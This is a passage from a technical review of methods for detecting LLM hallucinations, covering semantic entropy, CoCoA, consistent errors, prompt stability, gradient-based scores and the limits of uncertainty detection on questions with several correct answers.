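Here $u$ can be sequence probability, perplexity or mean token entropy, and $g_{*i}$ is the similarity between the answer and sample $i$. Multiplying by the dissimilarity corrects the score of "USA", which was 0.92 under sequence probability only because the country has other names. All the samples name the same country, so with a perfect similarity measure the dissimilarity and the product are both zero.

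The researchers compared the scores on four sets of questions, including trivia, multiple-choice exams and mathematics, using three base models (models without training to follow instructions). These are the average prediction-rejection ratios (PRR) when each model gave its most probable answer token by token, with the curve stopped once half the answers were gone:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
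|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| Degree matrix | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |

CoCoA did best in all three columns, and semantic entropy did worse than sequence probability, which needs much less computation. Vashurin and colleagues argue that averaging over all the samples adds noise when the aim is to judge one answer. The mix of questions may also have mattered, because a multiple-choice answer has hardly any wording to group. CoCoA's gain over sequence probability is modest given the extra computation that sampling requires, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that CoCoA may need too much computation where users need quick replies.

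CoCoA's multiplication does not help with questions that have several correct answers. With ten equally likely answers, the desert animal and the guessed author of a novel have the same token score, 2.30. Each also differs from about nine in ten samples, so CoCoA multiplies 2.30 by 0.9 and gives both a score of 2.07.

### Where grouping breaks

Farquhar and colleagues report a case where their method fails. They asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model answered "1 October 1998", and the reference answer was 1998. Of the three samples they print, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the algorithm put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Entropy computed without grouping did not flag it.

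A looser rule would fix this. Farquhar and colleagues use one for short claims taken from biographies, grouping two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. But this rule can also merge answers that differ in important ways. In another of their tests, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. Only "brain" is correct, so if a model gave both answers, merging them would hide the disagreement and could cause the detector to miss the error.

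Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues keep such answers in separate groups but record that one is a more precise version of the other, as "queen elizabeth ii" is of "queen elizabeth". Their score also accounts for answers the model could have given but that did not appear in the sample. Standard semantic entropy ignores these missing answers because it rescales the groups' probabilities, so five answers that together cover 80 percent of the model's probability can get the same score as five that cover 40 percent. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TriviaQA, the two changes together raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.832. The method needs token probabilities, so it cannot run on text alone.

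Answers can also overlap without either one entailing the other. For example, "solar and wind" and "wind and hydropower" are both correct answers to a request for examples of renewable energy, and both include wind. Strict grouping counts them as two unrelated meanings. A graph-based score can register the overlap, but it still treats the remaining difference as uncertainty.

When a sampled answer is ambiguous, the entropy score can depend on the order of the samples. An entailment judge might match "Queen Elizabeth" with either "Elizabeth I" or "Elizabeth II". If "Queen Elizabeth" comes first among the three samples, both full names could join its group, for an entropy of zero. If "Elizabeth II" comes first, "Queen Elizabeth" joins it but "Elizabeth I" starts a new group, and the entropy is 0.64. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found few such inconsistencies in short trivia answers. Standard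 grouping put about one mismatched pair in the same group for every 80 to 170 questions. They used an NLI model's verdicts to identify mismatches, so the count leaves out cases where the verdict itself was wrong.

Different answers can also describe the same event. Lin and colleagues use the example of someone asking in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the team won the 2017 season's final in February 2018, but a detector would put the two years in separate groups. Conversely, ten answers of "Georgia" would form one group even if the question leaves open whether the country or the American state is meant.

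Long answers are harder still to compare, because two biographies of one person can agree on some facts, differ on others and cover different topics. If a detector resampled the next sentence, one version might describe the person's family and another their profession, and the score would reflect the choice of topic. Farquhar and colleagues instead break a passage into separate claims and have an LLM write six questions that each claim might answer. The original model answers each question three times, for a total of 18 new answers per claim. The detector calculates semantic entropy over the three answers and the original claim, then averages the results for the six questions. On 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's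 errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

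## Factual questions: where the detectors work and which errors they miss

Consistency-based detectors do well on single-answer questions when a model's wrong answers vary. They miss errors that the model repeats consistently, and token-probability detectors often miss these too. Detectors therefore do worse on factual questions when more of the model's errors are consistent.

### How a model comes to repeat an error

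One test question asks who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. The answer key lists Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months before Rosa Parks. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) report in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that Llama 3 8B Instruct kept choosing Rosa Parks when they rearranged the prompt. They suggest that the model picked up the better-known story, which appears more often online. When asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the same model kept choosing the answer that the mouse will ask for a glass of milk. That is the plot of a children's picture book, so the model had learned a wrong association, whereas the Parks answer repeats a common misconception.

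A model learns by predicting text, so a falsehood that appears often in its training text can become as probable as a fact. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer "Rosa Parks" a probability of 0.97. Its sequence-probability score is 0.03, which makes it look safer than a correct answer with a probability of 0.8, which scores 0.22. Ten samples have about a three-in-four chance of all naming Parks, which would make the semantic entropy zero.

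The sampling temperature also affects whether an error looks consistent. If a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2 at a temperature of 1, fifteen samples will all be wrong only 3.5 percent of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.94, and all fifteen samples will be wrong about 40 percent of the time.

### How much the detectors lose

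In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much detectors depend on wrong answers varying from sample to sample. Four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each wrong answer, the researchers drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error consistent only if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested the detectors separately on consistent and inconsistent errors, using equal numbers of each. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models and two question sets.

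| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True): the model judges its own answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe: a small classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The researchers trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other.

Semantic entropy's low AUROC follows almost directly from the definition of a consistent error. Such an error has an entropy of about zero, so a correct answer can tie with it but can hardly score lower, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. The drop for token probabilities is more informative, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for agreement in meaning without looking at their probabilities. The token-probability detector still ranked them only slightly better than chance. The probe's AUROC of 0.75 suggests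 that the model's internal state contains some sign of the error that doesn't appear in its answers.

These figures also show how the mix of errors affects a detector's overall result. If a share $w$ of the wrong answers are consistent errors, then

$$AUROC_{\text{all}} = (1 - w)\, AUROC_{\text{inconsistent}} + w\, AUROC_{\text{consistent}}$$

The two averages for semantic entropy give an overall AUROC of 0.80 when a fifth of the errors are consistent and 0.67 when half are.

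The share of errors that are consistent may well grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model would then be wrong less often, but a consistency-based detector would catch a smaller fraction of its errors. Some of the consistent errors may be right answers that the answer key marks as wrong, since a model would repeat those too.

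### Stable answers and right answers

Ganesh and colleagues varied the prompt instead of resampling answers to one fixed prompt. They gave 16 open-weight models, none newer than Llama 3, 10 to 50 versions of each multiple-choice question. Depending on the question set, they shuffled the worked examples before the question, shuffled the answer options or paraphrased the text.

Accuracy hardly changed from one version to the next, but many individual answers changed. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were both right about 35 percent of the time, and their accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between versions. The Llama 2 model changed its answer to 61 percent of the questions in at least one version, compared with 31 percent for the Llama 3 model.

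The researchers called an answer stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt gave the same result at least 80 percent of the time. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, were stable. Med-HALT had many more unstable errors, which suggests that the models were often guessing.

They then tested whether four detection scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and stable answers from unstable ones. The scores were perplexity, the entropy over the answer options, a measure based on the model's internal state, and the model's own yes-or-no rating of its answer. For each model, they averaged each score over the right answers and over the wrong answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across the 16 models. Four scores on three question sets gave 12 tests for each comparison. Stable and unstable answers differed significantly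 (p < 0.05) in 11 of the 12 tests, but right and wrong answers did so in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the techniques detect consistency, not correctness, but their evidence supports a weaker claim, that these scores follow stability more closely than truth. A p-value shows whether a difference is reliable but doesn't measure how well a detector would rank individual answers, and averaging over all the answers hides much of the information a score might contain. The pattern also had exceptions. For example, on Wiki-FACTOR, where models choose the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, the yes-or-no rating separated right from wrong better than stable from unstable. None of the four scores compared sampled answers, so the study did not test semantic entropy.

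The researchers also argue that an unstable right answer deserves as much caution as an unstable wrong one, because another wording of the question might have produced an error. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust the model in general, but for a user who has just received the right answer, a flag is still a false alarm.

### Newer models that rarely vary

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, tested 13 detection methods on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used seven sets of tasks and usually drew ten samples per question at a temperature of 1. They grouped the answers by meaning by converting each one to a vector and comparing the vectors, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had checked for entailment.

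For many wrong answers, the samples all fell into one group, so they showed no visible disagreement. The share of wrong answers with this pattern ranged from 39 percent on AmbigQA to 99 percent on summaries of financial texts. Pawar and colleagues do not name the model behind this range. It is probably GPT-4.1-mini, because their token-based score failed on SQuAD in the same analysis, and GPT-4.1-mini was the only one of the four models for which that score fell below chance on SQuAD.

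These shares limit what semantic entropy can achieve. A wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a right one, so if a share $w$ of the wrong answers have zero entropy,

$$AUROC \le 1 - \frac{w}{2}$$

On the financial summaries, semantic entropy scored 0.504 with GPT-4.1-mini, just below the ceiling of 0.505. The ceiling for AmbigQA is much higher, at 0.805.

The table gives AUROC for GPT-5.4. CoCoA is the version that uses sequence probability.

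| Task | Semantic entropy | TopK | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: questions about a passage supplied to the model | 0.481 | 0.745 | 0.621 |
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.721 | 0.580 |
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.709 | 0.681 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.630 | 0.670 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.492 | 0.560 | 0.694 |
| Multi-part questions on long documents | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
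| Amounts on handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.812 | 0.770 |

TopK is the researchers' own token-based score. For $N$ sampled answers it is

$$U_{TopK} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_i^{(k)} + \mathrm{Var}_i(\bar{\ell}_i)$$

where $H_i^{(k)}$ is the average entropy over the $k$ most probable tokens at each step of answer $i$, and $\bar{\ell}_i$ is that answer's average token log-probability. The researchers asked for five candidate tokens per step, but GPT-5.4's interface returned only one. The entropy of a single candidate is zero, so for this model TopK measured only how much the average log-probability varied from one sampled answer to the next.

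Semantic entropy did better on AmbigQA, where many questions have several defensible answers, than on SQuAD or the finance questions, where the right answer is usually clear. With GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 0.63 on AmbigQA, 0.45 on SQuAD and 0.51 on finance. With GPT-5.1, the scores were 0.71, 0.56 and 0.52. These models rarely vary their answers to clear questions, even at a temperature of 1, so a consistency-based detector probably has almost nothing to measure. Their answers vary more on AmbigQA, and some of that variation accompanies errors.

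The pattern does not hold for every model. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy did as well on HotpotQA as on AmbigQA. With Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.53 on AmbigQA, SQuAD and finance. A score of 0.62 on AmbigQA is also weak, partly because correct answers vary there too. For example, the accepted answers to a question about the number of jurors in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. CoCoA was the best method on AmbigQA for all four models, but its AUROC was only between about 0.65 and 0.74.

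Different thresholds for grouping answers could explain part of the gap between clear and ambiguous questions, but they are probably not the main cause. The researchers required a similarity of 0.80 to group two SQuAD answers and 0.95 for AmbigQA, so SQuAD answers merged more easily. However, they also used 0.95 for the finance questions, and when they tried thresholds from 0.80 to 0.98 with GPT-4.1-mini, semantic entropy stayed below 0.55 on both SQuAD and finance.

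Grouping mattered more for the summaries and cheques, where a wrong figure barely changes a text's vector. Von Neumann entropy, a score computed from the similarities without grouping, reached 0.750 on the summaries and 0.774 on the cheques with GPT-5.4. Plain semantic entropy was at chance on both. Many of the errors there therefore varied across the sampled answers, but the grouping hid the differences. On SQuAD and finance, the ungrouped score reached only 0.549 and 0.538.

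TopK's good results should also be read with caution. Its AUROC on SQuAD was 0.745 with GPT-5.4, but 0.583 with GPT-5.1 and 0.451 with GPT-4.1-mini. Reply length was the strongest sign of error on SQuAD, but since the correct answers are short extracts from the passage, this may reflect the task's format more than hallucination.

The question sets were small, with 154 to 200 examples in six of them and 30 in the one on long documents. On every set, the best method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method. Pawar and colleagues report intervals only for GPT-4.1-mini. For semantic entropy, they are 0.54 to 0.72 on AmbigQA, 0.41 to 0.50 on SQuAD and 0.42 to 0.59 on finance. The gap between AmbigQA and SQuAD is therefore probably not due to chance, but the gap between AmbigQA and finance could be.

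### Making models vary more

The simplest fix is to raise the temperature. When Pawar and colleagues did this on HotpotQA, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 89 to 79 percent. The AUROC of their combined detector, a classifier trained on both semantic and token-based scores, rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On AmbigQA, the same change lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461. A higher temperature also makes right answers vary, so it helps only if it makes wrong answers vary more.

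Li and colleagues tried to produce this selective effect through training. They had found that Llama 3 8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on SQuAD. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on several differently worded versions of each correct answer, then trained them to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones. After training, wording varied more for both right and wrong answers, but meaning varied mainly when the model was wrong.

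Across the three models and three question sets, the full procedure raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.049 on average. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one answer per question, raised it by 0.024, so about half the gain did not depend on diversity. Fine-tuning can change which questions a model gets wrong, which makes the before and after figures harder to compare. Only people who can train the model can use the procedure, and nobody has shown that it doesn't make detection worse on questions with several correct answers. A model trained to vary its answers might, for example, name more desert animals and set off more false alarms.

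### Rephrased questions and second models

SAC3, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, also checks whether answers change when the question is reworded or put to a second model. The results on prompt variation suggest that rewording would expose some errors that plain sampling misses, particularly guesses like those on Med-HALT. It would help less with misconceptions, since most errors on TruthfulQA persisted through 50 rearrangements of the prompt. But those rearrangements only shuffled the worked examples, and rewording the questions might have a stronger effect.

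A second model helps if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made consistent errors. They estimate that sampling from both models, as SAC3 and similar methods do, takes 10 to 20 extra answers per question. They instead have the second model read the first model's answer once, and train a probe on the second model's internal state. The final score is a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from the first model's probe. On consistent errors, this method raised the average AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on the other question set, and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they were trained on the same one.

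This is the largest average improvement on consistent errors among these repairs, but much of it may come from consulting a more knowledgeable model. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered science questions, a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836–0.845, while one with about 70 billion raised it to 0.869–0.879. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the second model, the best weighting gave no weight to the first model's probe. A company checking its most capable model may have no stronger one to consult. Two models that learned the same popular story about Rosa Parks could also agree on it.

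Giving the model a source can make consistent errors detectable. When Ganesh and colleagues added passages retrieved from Wikipedia, accuracy rose and many stable errors became unstable. Different paraphrases of a question retrieved different documents, and the answers changed with them. A detector that compares answers to rephrased questions could flag these errors, but answers that had been right could also become unstable.

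### Gradient sensitivity

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look inside the model for a difference between facts and consistent errors. They hypothesise that a model learns a true fact from many contexts, so its answer stays stable under small disturbances, while it memorises an error from a few noisy examples. The model can be equally confident in both answers, but the error should be more fragile.

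Their detector works in three steps:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate program picks out the named entity in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. The detector computes a gradient $g$, which describes how the parameters in the model's last block would have to change to make that name more probable.
3. It adds random noise to the numerical representation of the question and computes the gradient again, giving $g'$.

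The score is

$$S = \|g\| \cdot \left(1 - \cos(g, g')\right)$$

It is high when the first gradient is large and the noise turns it in a different direction.

Liew and colleagues tested the score on questions to which Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B gave highly consistent answers, some right and some wrong. The score had the highest AUROC on all three question sets with both models, between 0.70 and 0.78. It beat the next-best method by about 0.12 on SQuAD with both models, but by only 0.005 to 0.027 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

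The consistency filter was looser than the one Tan and colleagues used. The sample-counting version of semantic entropy would score exactly 0.5 if the samples for every question agreed completely, but it reached 0.76 on one of these sets. Some of the errors must therefore have varied across the detector's samples, so the results do not show how well the gradient score would detect fully consistent errors.

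The method needs the model's gradients, so it can't be used on closed models, and it relies on the answer containing a named entity. It may also raise false alarms on rare facts, because a model may have memorised those from only a few examples too. Liew and colleagues consider this caution desirable in high-stakes settings. But by the same hypothesis, the method should be unable to tell common misconceptions from facts, because a model has usually been trained on them in many contexts.

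## Questions with several correct answers

A detector that measures only how a model's answers spread can give the same score to a model that picks one of ten desert animals, all correct, and a model that guesses among ten novelists. In a paper released in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, Tomov and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich prove that no formula can reliably tell the two apart if its only input is the model's distribution over answers. They also tested several kinds of detector on questions with more than one right answer. Performance fell close to chance on one question set and well below its usual level on another.

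The argument depends on dividing uncertainty into an aleatoric part, $H(p^*)$, and an epistemic part, $KL(p^* \| p)$, where $p^*$ is the true distribution over answers and $p$ is the model's. A detector of the model's ignorance should respond only to the epistemic part, but it can observe $p$ and not $p^*$.

### When one answer is right

When a question has only one correct answer, $y^*$, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic and equals $-\log p(y^*)$. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, so the entropy is 0.61 nats. The epistemic uncertainty is 0.36 nats if the more probable answer is correct and 1.20 nats if the other is. It cannot be below 0.36 nats, because no answer has a probability above 0.7.

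The same reasoning works for any number of answers. If the entropy is at least $\delta$, there is a highest probability, $\alpha_\delta$, that any single answer can have, so

$$KL(p^* \| p) \geq -\log \alpha_\delta$$

High entropy therefore guarantees that the model has held back probability from the right answer, whichever answer that is.

Low entropy carries no such guarantee, since a model can be sure of a wrong answer. What limits these cases is the model's average loss $\bar{L}$, the mean of $-\log p(y^*)$ over many questions. Take an entropy threshold $\delta$ so low that the top answer must have a probability of at least $\gamma$. If that answer is wrong, the right one has at most $1-\gamma$, which means a large loss on that question. A model with a low average loss cannot make many such mistakes:

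$$\Pr\left(KL(p^* \| p) \leq -\log\gamma \mid H(p) \leq \delta\right) \geq 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H(p) \leq \delta)}$$

For example, if the entropy is below about 0.20, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95, and a mistake has a loss of at least 3.00 nats. If 80 percent of questions fall below this threshold and the average loss is 0.3, then at least 87 percent of these confident answers are right. If the average loss is 1, the bound guarantees only 58 percent. The bound allows the remaining confident answers to be consistent errors.

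### When several answers are right

When a question can have several right answers, the same 0.7–0.3 split can reflect very different levels of ignorance. The entropy of $p$ is 0.61 in every row below.

| Which answers are right | $p^*$ | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the more probable one | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.36 |
| Only the less probable one | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.20 |
| Both, equally | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.09 |
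| Both, in the model's own proportions | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.61 | 0 |

The impossibility result is easiest to see with an even split, $p = (0.5, 0.5)$. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if both answers are equally right, because $p^*$ then equals $p$. It is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, if only one is right. Any function of $p$, including entropy and the probability of the top answer, must return the same number in both cases because its input is the same. Drawing more samples does not help, since that only makes the estimate of $p$ more precise.

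The general proof compares two choices of $p^*$ for any model distribution $p$ over $K$ possible answers. The epistemic uncertainty is zero if $p^* = p$, but it is at least $\log K$ if $p^*$ puts all its probability on the answer to which the model assigns the least.

This result shows that for any given score, some $p^*$ would make it fail, but not that such cases are common. They also occur with single-answer questions, where a 0.9 to 0.1 split between two answers means an epistemic uncertainty of 0.11 or 2.30, depending on which answer is right. Detectors still work on those questions because a good model rarely gives the right answer the smaller share. Researchers therefore have to measure how much worse detectors perform when a question has several right answers.

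The proof also does not rule out methods that use more information than $p$. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) describes one, in which a model is trained on pairs of answers to the same question. Suppose the model gives "heat" and "fuel" a probability of one half each. If both are right, knowing that one person answered "heat" does not help predict a second person's answer, so the model's probability for a second "heat" should stay at one half. If only one is right and the model does not know which, seeing "heat" should raise that probability to 1. The size of the shift measures the epistemic part of the model's uncertainty. A model cannot learn this difference from single answers, and most question sets supply only one answer per question.

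### Why an ensemble has the same problem

Statisticians often estimate epistemic uncertainty by running several models and measuring how much they disagree. If $p_\theta$ is the distribution of one model and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all of them, the usual measure is the mutual information:

$$MI = H(\bar{p}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]$$

The mutual information is high when each model gives one answer a high probability but the models disagree on which answer. It can never exceed the entropy of the models' average, $H(\bar{p})$, so on a single-answer question a high value guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, for the same reason that high entropy does. If the individual models are mostly accurate on such a question, each has little entropy, so the mutual information is close to $H(\bar{p})$.

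Neither argument holds when several answers are correct. Suppose three models are asked to name one of the three things a fire needs. One always says "heat", another "fuel" and the third "oxygen". The mutual information is $\log 3$, the highest possible value for three answers. If the three answers are equally good, though, the average of the models matches $p^*$ exactly and has no epistemic uncertainty.

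### Estimating the true distribution from Wikipedia

To test detectors against $p^*$, Tomov and colleagues needed questions for which they could estimate it. They assumed that an answer's probability should follow how often text states the corresponding fact. Since developers do not publish the training text of most models, they used English Wikipedia in its place. Their procedure has four steps:

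1. GPT-4.1 mini rewords a question so that it asks for one item, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", and picks out a keyword.
2. A search through 65 million short passages finds those that contain both the keyword and a candidate answer.
3. Gemma 3 12B reads up to 1,000 of these passages per answer and keeps those that state the fact. A passage that calls Steve Jobs the chief executive of Apple does not count as saying that he founded it.
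4. Each answer's share of the remaining passages becomes its probability.

The question about the fire triangle had 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives a nearly even $p^*$. A question about a princess in the film *Frozen* had a less even $p^*$, with 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna.

MAQA* and AmbigQA* keep only the questions for which every listed answer has at least one passage, which leaves 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA. The average entropy of $p^*$ is 1.11 in MAQA*, about the same as for three equally likely answers, and 0.64 in AmbigQA*, slightly less than for two. Many AmbigQA questions are underspecified, and rewording does not always turn them into clear requests for any one of several items, so AmbigQA* probably contains both kinds of question.

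The researchers estimated $p$ from 30 sampled answers per question. They assigned a probability of 0.01 to any answer that appeared in $p^*$ but never in the samples, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. Their printed formula may slightly exaggerate the mismatch between the distributions, because it weights each sampled answer by its probability even though probable answers already appear more often in the sample. With many samples, the formula would turn a true split of 0.7 to 0.3 between two answers with one wording each into about 0.84 to 0.16. A model that matched $p^*$ perfectly would then have a measured epistemic uncertainty of 0.07 instead of zero.

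### How far the scores fell

The experiment used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. TriviaQA was the single-answer comparison. The researchers measured concordance, which is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher detector score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the range over the six models, except for the ensemble, which has one value for the three base models and one for the three tuned models.

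| Detector | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Maximum sentence probability: how improbable the model's most probable answer is | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR: token probabilities weighted by relevance and by similarity between samples | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
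| Linear probe of the model's internal state | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe of the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Iterative prompting, a method designed for questions with several answers, did about as badly as semantic entropy. The ensemble's score fell the most, from one of the best on TriviaQA to chance on MAQA*.

Tomov and colleagues describe these results as near random, which is fair for MAQA* but too strong for AmbigQA*. In a further analysis of Gemma 3 12B, they split the questions at an epistemic uncertainty of $\log 2$ and computed an ordinary AUROC. Semantic entropy scored 0.93 on TriviaQA, 0.56 on MAQA* and 0.75 on AmbigQA*. They attribute the higher values on AmbigQA* to its many questions where $p^*$ has almost no entropy because one answer dominates the counts.

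The impossibility proof does not cover probes, because they read the model's internal state, which contains more information than $p$. The researchers trained each probe to predict the epistemic uncertainty from the model's state at the last token of the question. Probes were among the better detectors on MAQA*, but their scores were still low, possibly in part because the training sets were small. Each of the three rounds of cross-validation left only about 312 of the 468 questions for training, which is few for a probe that reads thousands of numbers. When the probes had to predict only whether the epistemic uncertainty was above $\log 2$, their AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.69 on MAQA*, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 on TriviaQA.

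Larger models made the contrast sharper. These are the concordance scores of semantic entropy for four sizes of Gemma 3:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

A small model often can't produce any of the correct answers and spreads its probability over wrong ones, so high entropy still indicates that it lacks the answer. A larger model can produce more of the correct answers, and more of its entropy comes from spreading probability among them. If this trend continues, entropy will become even less informative on questions with several correct answers as models improve.

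Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduced the models' entropy to about zero for most questions in MAQA* and AmbigQA*, even when several answers were right. A consistency-based detector therefore raises few false alarms on such a model, but it also has little variation between answers to use for detecting errors. On TriviaQA, tuning lowered the concordance of semantic entropy from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen, but raised it slightly for Llama.

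### The reversal at high aleatoric uncertainty

Concordance fell steadily as the entropy of $p^*$ rose. On the most ambiguous questions, many detectors had a concordance below 0.5, so a higher detector score tended to indicate *less* epistemic uncertainty.

On questions like the desert one, low entropy is a sign that the model doesn't match $p^*$. If four animals are equally likely under $p^*$, a model that divides its probability evenly among them matches $p^*$, even though its entropy is 1.39. A model that gives "camel" 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of only 0.17, but it is far from $p^*$, with an epistemic uncertainty of 2.08.

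Tomov and colleagues point out that the detector's problem is that a question's aleatoric uncertainty is unknown. Low entropy would be a warning if $p^*$ were known to be almost even, and high entropy would be a warning if the question were known to have one right answer. Users ask both kinds of question, and the score does not indicate which kind was asked.

### Is frequency in text a fair standard?

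All of these scores depend on counts of Wikipedia passages. Tomov and colleagues defend using these counts by arguing that an ideal model trained on ever more text would converge on the frequencies in that text, so a model should be able to learn $p^*$ from it. They also found that their models were closer to $p^*$ on questions whose answers had higher counts.

But how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that writers tend to report the extraordinary and leave out what readers already know, a pattern called reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which appear in news text far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. If someone asked for one kind of vehicle accident, a $p^*$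 built from news text would give plane crashes the higher probability. A model that had learned the real accident rates would then appear to have high epistemic uncertainty.

Large models do depart from text frequencies in this way, at least sometimes. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models including PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects. Their results suggest that very large models can overcome some of the bias in how often words appear together. The fire triangle, however, has no corresponding real-world frequency, because fire needs all three components. The difference between 32 passages and 25 reflects only how people happen to write about them.

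To check how much their results depended on the counts, Tomov and colleagues rebuilt $p^*$ from two much larger text collections, RedPajama-V1 and the Pile, without verifying each passage. For Gemma 3 12B, the concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA* was 0.55 with Wikipedia, 0.55 with RedPajama-V1 and 0.53 with the Pile. On AmbigQA* the figures were 0.66, 0.65 and 0.60.

The distributions were also similar. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two distributions, was between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on the corpora and question set. For a question with two answers, the divergence would be 0.05 nats if one corpus favoured the first answer by 66 to 34 and the other favoured the second by the same margin. Most questions had a divergence close to zero, so a minority must have differed considerably.

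In another check, the researchers treated the counts as a sample from an unknown $p^*$ and averaged over the distributions that could have produced them. When they gave the counts the least weight, semantic entropy's concordance fell from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA*. They take this as further support for their findings, but the support is weak because a vaguer target would lower almost any detector's score.

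These checks show that the result does not depend on Wikipedia in particular. But all three corpora could share the same reporting bias, so how often an answer appears in text may not match how likely it ought to be. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that LLMs approach these frequencies even with unlimited data.

Even with a perfect $p^*$, $KL(p^* \| p)$ may not measure epistemic uncertainty. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) argues that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth, because it is not a property of the data or of the process that generates it. On this view, the divergence measures how wrong a model's distribution is, which can differ from how unsure the model should be. For example, a model that reached the right distribution by luck would have a divergence of zero even if it should be unsure.

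### Does a model need to match the distribution?

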